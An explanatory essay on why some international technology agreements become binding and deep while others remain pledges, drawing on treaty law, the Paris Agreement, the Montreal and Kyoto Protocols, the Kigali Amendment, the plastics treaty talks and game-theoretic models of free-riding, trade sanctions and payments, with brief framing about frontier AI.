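# Why some international agreements on technology bind and others remain pledges, and what this means for frontier AI

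## What makes an agreement binding, and what makes it costly

States have made agreements about technology for well over a century, with uneven results. Some of these agreements impose substantial burdens on governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to destroy their stocks, and the Montreal Protocol obliges them to phase out the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Under other agreements, governments signed a statement of good intentions and carried on much as before. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have explained the difference in several ways. The question now also matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because rivals would have to comply with any international limit on such models.

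Much of the public argument depends on the word "binding", which people use in two senses. An agreement can be legally binding, or it can be binding in the everyday sense that a government has to do something expensive that it would not otherwise have done. Many agreements are binding in only one sense.

### What a treaty is

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force since 1980, sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". An "accord" or a "charter" may therefore be a treaty or not, depending on whether the states meant international law to govern it. The international lawyer Daniel Bodansky notes in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments* (2015) that treaties contain final clauses, which lay down how a state consents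 and when the text takes effect. Such clauses would make little sense in a document without legal force, so their presence suggests that a text is a treaty. A stated intention that creates no legal obligation is a pledge, whoever makes it. A company's promise to a government falls outside the Vienna definition, which covers only agreements between states.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signing normally fixes the text and signals an intention to join. Under the Vienna Convention, a signature alone binds a state only if the treaty provides for that or the states have otherwise agreed to it. Ratification is the later act by which the state consents to be bound, in most countries after a vote in the legislature. Between the two, a signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear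 that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has been in this position ever since. It has not ratified the convention, though its officials accept many of the rules as customary law.

A ratified treaty takes effect only once it meets the conditions for entry into force, which its text usually sets. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, needed ratification by at least 55 states that together produced at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. If the text sets no conditions, every state that negotiated the treaty must first consent to be bound. Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, the states that have joined it, and they may not use their own domestic law to justify breaking it. It creates no obligation for a non-party without that state's consent.

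No authority above states makes them keep their treaties. If a party commits a serious breach and the treaty has no rule of its own for the case, the other parties must decide how to respond. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach hits especially hard may suspend the treaty towards the offender. These remedies work tolerably well for exchanges of favours but badly for shared problems. If one country breaks a treaty on air pollution, for example, its neighbours may drop their own limits in response, which makes the air dirtier for everyone. A further rule, better suited to arms treaties, lets any of the other parties suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of them all.

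Courts play a limited role in enforcing international agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half contain any provision for settling disputes. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements do, compared with roughly twice that share of the human rights agreements.

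### Obligation, precision, depth and enforcement

People conflate four things when they call an agreement "binding." The narrowest is legal obligation: a provision either creates a legal duty or does not. Bodansky concedes that legal obligation is hard to define without circularity. Drawing on the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, he locates it in a state of mind, the sense among officials that a rule requires compliance and does not merely invite it.

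Precision is how exactly a rule defines compliance. A treaty can be legally binding but constrain almost nobody if it only requires its parties to take "appropriate measures". A text without legal force can also be precise. The Basel Accord of 1988 set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8% for international banks, although the committee of banking supervisors behind it has stated that its conclusions "were never intended to" have legal force.

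Enforcement, meaning the consequences of a breach, does not require a legal obligation either. Under the Pelly Amendment, a US statute, the president can restrict trade with a country whose conduct weakens an international conservation programme, even if that country has broken no law. And many binding treaties provide no penalty for a breach.

Agreements also differ in depth, which is how far they require a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes depth from legal form and monitoring, and notes that some agreements require demanding policy changes while others merely ratify the existing state of affairs. The same agreement can also be deeper for some parties than for others. A whaling ban is deep for a country with a whaling fleet but requires no change from a landlocked one. Raustiala expects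 powerful states to shape commitments to their liking, so agreements are usually deeper for their weaker members. He also expects the states for which an agreement is deepest to be the most likely to stay out.

The academic terms "hard law" and "soft law" do not match these distinctions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal character of an international arrangement into obligation, precision and delegation, where delegation means that states let a court or another third party interpret and apply the rules. In the usage that developed around this scheme, an arrangement is hard law if it is strong on all three and soft law if it is weak on any of them. Soft law therefore includes a vague treaty with no court, even though it is legally binding, as well as a precise text with no legal force.

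Raustiala rejects the category of soft law. He points out that negotiators rarely if ever label an accord soft law; they choose between a legal agreement and a non-legal one, and legality does not come in degrees. Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, report that scholars have not settled whether soft law is a coherent category. The dispute is partly about words, but Raustiala's usage has a practical advantage. If an official calls a text "soft", a listener cannot tell whether it lacks legal force, clear rules or a tribunal, and each of those defects has a different remedy. It is clearer to reserve "binding" for an obligation that a state has accepted under international law. Depth is not one of the three components, so an agreement could have full legal force, exact rules and a standing court and still require only what its parties were already doing.

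### The Paris Agreement

Disagreement over the Paris Agreement of December 2015 shows what happens when legal obligation is confused with enforcement. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who co-wrote *The Concept of Legalization*, called the agreement essentially a statement of good intentions because it has no enforceable rules and no sanctions. Bodansky, in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016), agrees that it has no sanctions but replies that an agreement can be a treaty without them. The Paris Agreement has the final clauses of a treaty, states ratify it, and it creates legal obligations, though not in every article.

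Governments had argued for two decades over whether climate agreements should be legally binding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding emission targets, but by the time it came into force the countries with targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 ended in a political agreement without legal force, disappointing those who had hoped for a treaty. When negotiators met in Durban in 2011 to start the next round, the European Union, the United States, the small island states and many others wanted a mandate for a new legal agreement, while India wanted to leave room for something less. After the conference had overrun by more than 36 hours, they settled on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Nobody could say with authority what the last option meant, so both sides could accept it.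 By early 2015 there was a tacit consensus that the outcome would be a treaty, and governments were arguing instead about which verbs its provisions should use.

In a treaty, "shall" generally marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The sharpest dispute concerned nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate plans, usually with an emissions target, that each country writes for itself. A duty to *achieve* them was out of reach, because the United States, China and India had already refused targets of the Kyoto kind. The European Union proposed a duty to *implement* them, an obligation about conduct and not about results. The United States saw too little difference between the two and refused. It did join the EU in pressing for strong duties of procedure, and those went into the text:

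- Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs that it intends to achieve.
- It must submit a new one every five years, and each must go further than the last.
- It must supply the information that others need to understand its plan, and account for its emissions so as to avoid double counting.
- It must regularly report its emissions and its progress towards its target.

A party breaks the Paris Agreement if it files no plan but, on Bodansky's reading, not if it files a plan, reports honestly and misses its own target. One sentence comes close to requiring parties to meet their targets: they "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their contributions. Bodansky gives several reasons why it stops short of that. Parties need only "pursue" measures; lawyers generally read the similar word "aim" in the 1992 climate convention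 as creating no obligation; and the sentence refers to "Parties" together, whereas the drafters wrote "each Party" when they wanted an individual duty (though not, he admits, consistently). His analysis dates from 2016. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice took a stricter view, holding that a state's discretion over the content of its plan has limits and that it must make a diligent effort to carry the plan out. Even on this view, a state is not obliged to achieve the numbers in its plan.

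The last issue the conference settled was the verb in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement, which concerns economy-wide, absolute emission targets for developed countries. Negotiators had meant the article as a recommendation, but the final text said "shall" instead of "should". This mattered to the American delegation, which had worked to keep every obligation within what a president could accept without a new Senate vote: duties of procedure, duties the Senate had already approved in 1992, and duties that matched existing US law. A new legal duty to adopt an economy-wide target arguably fell outside all three. The conference treated "shall" as an error and corrected it, and the agreement was adopted. The United States had already put forward an economy-wide target, so the correction changed the legal form of its commitment but not its depth.

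### How form and depth combine

Legal form and depth vary separately enough that history offers an example of every pairing.

| | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): parties must destroy their chemical weapons | Moscow Treaty (2002): the United States and Russia put into law nuclear cuts that both presidents had already announced |
| **Non-binding** | Presidential nuclear initiatives (1991): Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons | Forest Principles (1992): general principles on managing forests, with no targets |

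The nuclear initiatives are a surprising entry because the United States and the Soviet Union undertook them without a treaty or inspections. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within about a week. The Moscow Treaty looks like the opposite case. Its cuts were large, but the White House described it as codifying reductions that the American and Russian presidents had already announced, so the legal text added little. These placements are judgements, because an agreement's depth depends on what governments would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

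Form and depth affect each other. Bodansky, following the economist Scott Barrett, treats the effect of an agreement as the product of its ambition, the number of states that take part, and how well they comply. Legal obligation probably helps compliance. But governments negotiate more cautiously when the result will be law, and they may make weaker commitments or stay out. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because the protocol's targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. This makes agreements that are both deep and binding, the kind that matters most for dangerous technologies, the hardest to reach.

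### Free-riding

That wariness stems from a problem of incentives. Suppose that ten countries fish the same sea and the stock is shrinking. Each country that holds back its fleet for a season loses $1 million in catch, but the resulting recovery of the stock is worth $0.3 million to each of the ten. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = $2 million. If nine hold back and one keeps fishing, that one gains 9 × 0.3 = $2.7 million. Every country is better off if all hold back than if none do, but each would gain another $0.7 million by fishing while the other nine hold back. Benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing the cost is called free-riding.

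Even with a treaty, a country that wants to keep fishing can decline to join and so not be bound, join and cheat, or join and later leave. Since no higher authority will stop it, a deep agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to keep it and no outsider prefers to stay out.

There are four main accounts of how states overcome or avoid this difficulty. The first is that states accept deep and binding limits when they have a technical substitute, another product or method that delivers most of the same benefit at a tolerable cost, because they then have little to give up. The second is that trade restrictions on non-parties and payments to reluctant states make joining more attractive than staying out. The third is that states bind themselves when they can verify one another's compliance without exposing secrets they need to keep. The fourth disputes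 that binding rules are the goal, and holds that states often promise more, join in greater numbers and achieve more under pledges than under law.

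## The view that cheap substitutes make binding limits possible

In the fishing example, holding back costs a country $1 million and brings it only $0.3 million. Suppose fish farms can replace most of the lost catch, so that holding back costs just $0.2 million. Each country then gains a net $0.1 million by holding back, whatever the other nine do. A treaty is still worth having, because each country gains another $2.7 million if the other nine hold back, but no country gains by cheating on it. On this view, states accept a binding limit when a technical substitute has cut the cost of complying below what each state gains from its own compliance.

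### What the United States expected from Montreal and Kyoto

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an article first published in 2007, makes the case by comparing two treaties about the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, because they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States pushed hard for it and ratified it without a dissenting vote. It then stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Europe moved the other way: France, Italy and the United Kingdom urged caution over ozone, and European governments later favoured limits on greenhouse gases. Sunstein concludes that a general taste for treaties, or for environmental protection, cannot explain these reversals. He puts more weight on what each government expected to gain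 and to pay, and gives these estimates for the United States:

| Billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit under the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit from acting alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Cost, in either case | 21 | 325 |
| Net result under the treaty | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result from acting alone | +1,352 | −325 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the ozone figures in 1988. They rest on a forecast of more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, compared with 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain, and Sunstein allows that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of the United States acting alone sixty-fold, the country would still have come out ahead. The treaty added about $2.2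 trillion to the American gain at no further cost to the United States, because it brought cuts by other countries. The EPA's analysis appeared after the negotiations, but the White House Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion while officials were still arguing over the American position, and its work settled the argument.

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published the climate figures in 2000, except for the zero, which is Sunstein's own rough assumption. They calculated that the Kyoto Protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for China, India and other developing countries. A fully global market in emission permits would have cut the cost to the United States to $91 billion, still more than seven times the benefit. Sunstein warns that different assumptions, especially about how much weight to give future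 generations, would greatly raise the estimated benefits. His argument depends only on prominent analysts having offered these figures when the United States was deciding.

In a reply to the article, Daniel Magraw questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support this argument and suggests that governments may act on climate for other reasons. Sunstein himself describes a case that fits the argument poorly. In 2006 California passed a law to cut its emissions to 25% below the level expected for 2020, even though the cut would impose real costs on its citizens and would not measurably affect the climate by itself. Sunstein suggests that the state was betting that others would follow and that technology would get cheaper.

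Before 1987, the United States had banned CFCs only in aerosols. The ozone figures also don't explain why it stopped there, because if acting alone was worth more than a trillion dollars, it should have restricted every use without waiting for other countries. A national total doesn't show who pays, and the cost of a CFC ban would have fallen first on a handful of chemical companies.

### How the CFC makers changed sides

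General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. They are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers came to use them for cooling, sprays, insulating foam and cleaning electronics. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstruct DuPont's decisions with help from company officials.

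In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The reaction with ozone does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. Without waiting for the research, its customer Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, as did Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries.

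The aerosol bans fit the substitutes view closely. A pump spray or a roll-on deodorant does the same job at no extra cost, and governments acted without any treaty. But DuPont learned from the bans that a rule confined to a few countries helps competitors elsewhere. European governments let their producers keep selling CFCs for sprays, and by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with idle factories, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

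Refrigerators and air conditioners had no equivalent of the pump spray. DuPont began looking for replacement chemicals in the mid-1970s and had identified several by the end of the decade, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. When the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. The pressure for controls then eased, because the incoming Reagan administration disliked new regulation and reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

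In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next summer two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would deplete ozone significantly under almost every scenario they tried. One of them and the director of the Alliance also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont declared its support for a worldwide limit. It recalled that in 1980 it had published a list of workable alternatives for some uses, and complained that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise them. It estimated that with the right incentives they could be on sale in volume in about five years, the time needed to test for toxicity, build new factories and redesign equipment.

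Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998. DuPont backed the treaty but still maintained that the science justified limiting production, not cutting it immediately. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and Joseph Glas set the turn of the century as the date in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. In London in 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

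The new chemicals were similar in structure to the old ones. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms in each molecule. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which still harms ozone but much less. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine and does not harm the ozone layer. Producers offered HCFCs as a stopgap and HFCs as the longer-term replacement.

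### Why the old producers wanted the new market

By the 1980s the main CFCs were a poor business. Any competent chemical company could make them, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. Few companies could manage the difficult chemical engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars that the substitutes required, so the leading producers could expect less competition and better margins. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected the substitutes to sell at five to ten times the price of the CFCs.

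At that price nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs remained on sale. The producers therefore needed governments to ban CFCs in every major market, or European companies would gain from American restraint, as they had with aerosols. Buyers had little reason to fight a ban, because the refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. So although the substitutes were expensive by the kilogram, they were "cheap" in that they added little to the final bill and were a source of profit to the companies best placed to block a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the resulting coalition as one of "the green and the greedy".

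The plan worked only in part. Electronics manufacturers had cleaned circuit boards with DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, but instead of buying a substitute from DuPont, they switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the CFCs still in production and in 1990 passed limits on HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Small producers, particularly in developing countries, could not make the new chemicals and lost their market.

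### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

Sunstein writes that American industry began to shift in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. If so, the Montreal Protocol put into law a change already under way, and a technology without a substitute is a bad candidate for a binding limit. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued instead that the protocol pushed industry in directions it had considered impossible two years earlier.

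There is good evidence that substitutes existed before 1987. Chemists had patented compounds in this family in the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production. DuPont's own list of substitutes dated from 1980. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough and was backing controls to exploit it.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts statistically. She took 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year. She compared them with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone, choosing those whose counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. A divergence after that year would suggest that the protocol had made a difference. Patents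 mentioning the substitutes had been few and steady in number, but from 1988 to 1992 the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison implied, a rise of almost 400%. The number of articles rose even more steeply.

A different method treats the 14 molecules as one and compares them with a weighted average of other chemicals. This avoids counting the same patent several times, as 40% of the patents name more than one of the molecules. It gives a rise of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

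Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had made a breakthrough before the treaty and kept it hidden. Patent counts rose gradually over several years. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, the counts would have jumped as soon as the treaty created a market, because each company would have rushed to patent before its competitors. Consumer pressure after the discovery of the ozone hole doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since patents grew about as much for molecules that were never used in consumer appliances.

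Her estimate includes the effects of everything that followed the signing: ratification, the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that carried them out. It cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of the domestic rules American companies had begun to expect in 1986, before the treaty existed. Patents also measure effort rather than success. The results are stronger evidence about expected regulation than about international law, although DuPont needed an international rule to be sure that its European competitors would face the same limits.

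These findings suggest that chemists knew of the molecules well before 1987, but that companies turned them into products because they expected CFCs to become illegal. Companies stopped the research around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. The science of the ozone layer had also changed by then, but DuPont's sales department still faced customers who would not pay more for a substitute while they could buy CFCs.

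The order in which governments tightened the rules made this easier. Many of the early cuts were cheap, because users could recycle CFCs, waste less of them or switch to chemicals already on sale. The later cuts, above all in refrigeration and air conditioning, required new products. The 50% target of 1987 was roughly what the industry believed it could deliver, and governments moved to a full ban three years later, when research was well under way. The substitutes view needs Dugoua's distinction between costs that are already low and costs that are expected to be low. Earlier economic models predicted that states reach agreements only when the costs are low. At Montreal the costs were expected to be low, but companies still had to do the work of lowering them.

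The view therefore holds only in a weaker form, that states accept a binding limit if they expect a tolerable substitute by the time the limit starts to constrain them. This leaves more room for agreements on technologies that have no ready substitute, including frontier AI, but only if someone can say what the substitute would be, as chemists could in 1987 with the 14 molecules.

### The Kigali Amendment

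HFCs spare the ozone layer but add to global warming. Many of them trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and their use grew quickly as they replaced the older chemicals. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to cut HFCs by 80–85% in stages that end between 2036 and 2047, with later dates for developing countries.

Substitutes were already on sale for many uses. European households had owned refrigerators that run on the hydrocarbon isobutane since the 1990s. Honeywell and DuPont had developed a new refrigerant for car air conditioners after the European Union restricted the existing one in 2006, so here too a rule came before one of the substitutes. American industry campaigned for the amendment. Its leading advocate was the successor to the Alliance that DuPont had helped set up to oppose CFC controls, and the US Chamber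 of Commerce also campaigned for it. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republicans, and by January 2026 it had 172 parties.

Comparing Kigali with Paris is a better test than comparing Montreal with Kyoto, because HFCs and carbon dioxide both warm the climate. Many of the governments that accepted binding cuts in HFCs at Kigali had refused them for carbon dioxide in Paris ten months earlier. A limited number of manufacturers could replace HFCs, whereas carbon dioxide comes from most of the world's energy use. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of substitutes, because HFCs are also a far smaller part of any economy, and negotiators could add them to a treaty that already had trade rules and a fund for poorer countries.

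### The plastics treaty talks

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member state, called for a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution and hoped to have it within about two years. Millard (2026) reports in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* that the world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, half of it for single-use items. Talks in Busan, South Korea, that were meant to be final ended without a deal in late 2024, and another attempt failed in Geneva in August 2025. The chair resigned that October. In February 2026 governments elected a Chilean diplomat, Julio Cordano, to replace him, in a vote that several oil-producing states had tried to delay.

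The main dispute is over whether the treaty should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want it to address the growth of production, and the European Union has ruled out a treaty that covers only waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and prefer to focus on collecting and reusing plastic. Heads of delegation met informally in Bangkok at the end of September 2026, and CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported Cordano's view that an agreement was within reach.

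By early December Cordano had written a paper with draft options for each article. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, one option would exclude the production of new plastic, or at least its volume, from the treaty. Environmental groups called the paper a gift to the industry, and Cordano replied that a negotiation has to include everybody. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. As of late 2026 there is no treaty, and the limit on production that would make one deep may be left out of the text.

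The substitutes view explains part of this. Plastics are many materials with thousands of uses. Paper, glass or refillable containers can replace some plastic packaging, but much medical equipment and electrical insulation has no substitute that matches plastic on price and performance. A cap on total production covers the uses that are hard to replace along with the easy ones, as if governments in 1978 had tried to ban CFCs in refrigerators as well as in sprays. Producers' incentives also differ. DuPont expected to sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, whereas a company that turns oil into plastic has no obvious advantage in selling glass bottles or running refill schemes.

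But the rules of the talks may explain the failure equally well. Delegates have sought consensus, which lets a few states hold up a text that most of the others want, and some campaigners see majority voting as the solution. If the procedure is the obstacle, a willingness to vote in Nairobi should produce limits on production, at least among the states that want them. If the lack of substitutes is the obstacle, governments will probably agree on waste and on a list of easily replaced products, without limiting total production.

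## The view that trade measures and payments make treaties hold

If governments that want to limit plastic production win a vote in Nairobi, those that oppose a limit can stay out of the treaty, keep producing and sell to everyone else. A substitute removes this problem only if it is so cheap that each state would switch to it without a treaty. The second account of why agreements bind is that members can refuse to trade with outsiders or pay them to join. Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that a costly treaty on a shared problem usually needs both.

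### Why fixing one weakness creates another

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must secure participation, compliance and deep emissions cuts all at once. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. Nearly every state has joined the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, and all of them comply with it, because it does not require anyone to cut emissions.

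The Kyoto Protocol shows how the conditions work against each other. When the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried about leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to states that do not limit it. They refused to ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. They got it, which kept them in the treaty but loosened its limits.

Countries could also comply with a treaty while changing little. Kyoto let countries buy unused emission allowances from one another, and the former communist countries had plenty to sell because their economies had shrunk after 1990. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, gives the example of Japan, whose emissions by 2006 were more than 5% above their 1990 level, although its target was 6% below. Japan bought allowances from Ukraine, whose emissions had more than halved. The purchases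 helped Japan comply but did not reduce emissions, because Ukraine would never have used the allowances. Real penalties could also weaken a treaty, because states that expect to face them will insist on limits they are sure to meet.

Keeping states in a treaty is the hardest of these problems. The worst a member can do is act as though it had never joined. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, reasons that if the other members have a credible punishment severe enough to stop a state from leaving, they can deter smaller breaches with smaller punishments. He cites Russia, which once threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The other parties hinted that they would restrict trade with Russia, and this was enough to make it comply.

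### An illustration with ten states

In a hypothetical example, ten equal states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3.5, and each cut gives every state, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone loses 2.5 (1 − 3.5), but if all ten cut, each gains 6.5 (10 − 3.5).

Suppose first that there are no trade measures, and that the members of a treaty cut only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. Three members would not cut, because each would gain 3 from the group's cuts and lose 3.5 by making its own, a net loss of 0.5. Four would cut, because each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the leaver would get nothing. With five members, each gets 1.5, but one that leaves gets 4, because the remaining four keep cutting. So the group shrinks back to four. The six outsiders get 4 each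 and have no reason to join. The ten states together gain 26, compared with 65 if all of them cut.

Payments alone do not solve this. A fifth state gets 4 outside the agreement and would get 1.5 inside, so it would want at least 2.5 to join. Its cut is worth 4 to the existing members combined, so they can afford to pay. But once it has joined, any of the states that paid can leave and collect 4, because the remaining four are enough to keep cutting. Barrett reports that, more generally, payments alone hardly change what states can sustain when they have to enforce an agreement themselves.

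Suppose the treaty also requires its members to stop trading with every non-member, and that each lost trading link reduces each side's payoff by 1. An outsider gains 1 from each member's cut and loses 1 from each member's refusal to trade, so its payoff is always zero.

| Other states already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 3.5 − 9 = −11.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 − 3.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
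| 6 | 7 − 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| 9 | 10 − 3.5 − 0 = 6.5 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

A state gains by joining once six others have joined, and loses by joining before that. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either no state joins, because none wants to be first, or every state joins and the treaty is self-enforcing, because none wants to leave. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do.

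This is why treaties set a minimum number of ratifications. The first state to join would lose heavily if the obligations applied at once. But if the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it, the early ones risk nothing while they wait, and once the seventh ratifies, each member has 0.5 instead of zero. The eighth state then gains 2.5 by joining, and the ninth and tenth gain more. A threshold of four would be too low, because each member would end up with 4 − 3.5 − 6 = −5.5. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from parties that together made up two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A threshold does little by itself, though. Kyoto also had one, but it had no penalty for countries that stayed out.

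The example assumes that members would actually sever trade. If nine states are in and one is out, each of the nine loses 1 by cutting it off and gains nothing directly, so the outsider may suspect that they will not do it. Whether that suspicion is justified explains much of the difference between ozone and carbon.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept states in

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production of ozone-depleting chemicals and also its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. If it limited only production, a member could close its own factories and import CFCs from a country outside the treaty. The consumption limit prevents this. It also makes staying out of the treaty less profitable, because outsiders have fewer customers.

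The main penalty for staying out is a ban on trade between parties and non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Governments originally meant to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC. The parties dropped the idea after experts advised that it was unworkable, since an inspector cannot tell how a factory cleaned a board.

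The ban was credible because of leakage. After the American aerosol ban of the 1970s, American chemical companies had lost sales to European ones, so producers inside the new treaty had good reason to want outsiders kept out of their markets. In the example, suppose open trade lets the tenth state take over business worth 1.5 to each of the nine members. Cutting off trade costs each member 1, so they are better off doing it whether or not the tenth state then joins. Barrett finds this ironic, since leakage usually makes cooperation harder.

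The protocol's cuts are also permanent. Developing countries got later deadlines and easier limits at first, but they have to reach the same end point as other countries. Barrett thinks the permanence encourages companies to invest in replacements.

Payments became part of the treaty in 1990, when the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it according to the scale the United Nations uses to set its members' dues. The fund covers the extra costs developing countries incur by complying. By 2009 it had received more than $2.5 billion.

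When a trade threat already exists, payments can keep a treaty from harming the poor states that join. Suppose that one of the ten states in the example is poor and values each cut at only 0.2. If everyone joins, it gets 10 × 0.2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so it would have preferred no treaty. If it alone stays out, it gets 9 × 0.2 − 9 = −7.2. The trade threat is therefore strong enough to force it into a treaty that harms it. A payment of 1.5 would make up its loss, and its cut is worth 9 to the other nine combined. Barrett argues that Montreal's trade ban was legitimate because the fund covered the cost of complying, so a developing country that stayed out was refusing a fair deal, and because every party had a say in the rules.

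India was an important test. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India changed its mind in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking as other countries joined, and because joining brought the promise of payments. It is unclear from this case which incentive mattered more. This account is also slightly at odds with Barrett's statement that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, though India may have acted on the sales it expected to lose.

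About two dozen countries signed the protocol at the start, and every member of the United Nations has since joined it. The trade ban only partly explains this. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, and the United States expected to gain even by acting alone, so it needed no threat. The ban probably mattered most for countries with less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and more to gain from selling to countries that had stopped production.

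### Why Kyoto's penalties did not work

Kyoto's targets for developed countries covered only the five years from 2008 to 2012. A coal-fired power station lasts 40 or 50 years, so a five-year target gives a power company little reason to build something else. Barrett thinks permanent targets alone would not have helped, because governments would have refused to enforce them if cheap clean technology failed to arrive. Montreal's limits could be permanent because negotiators set them after asking which chemicals could replace which.

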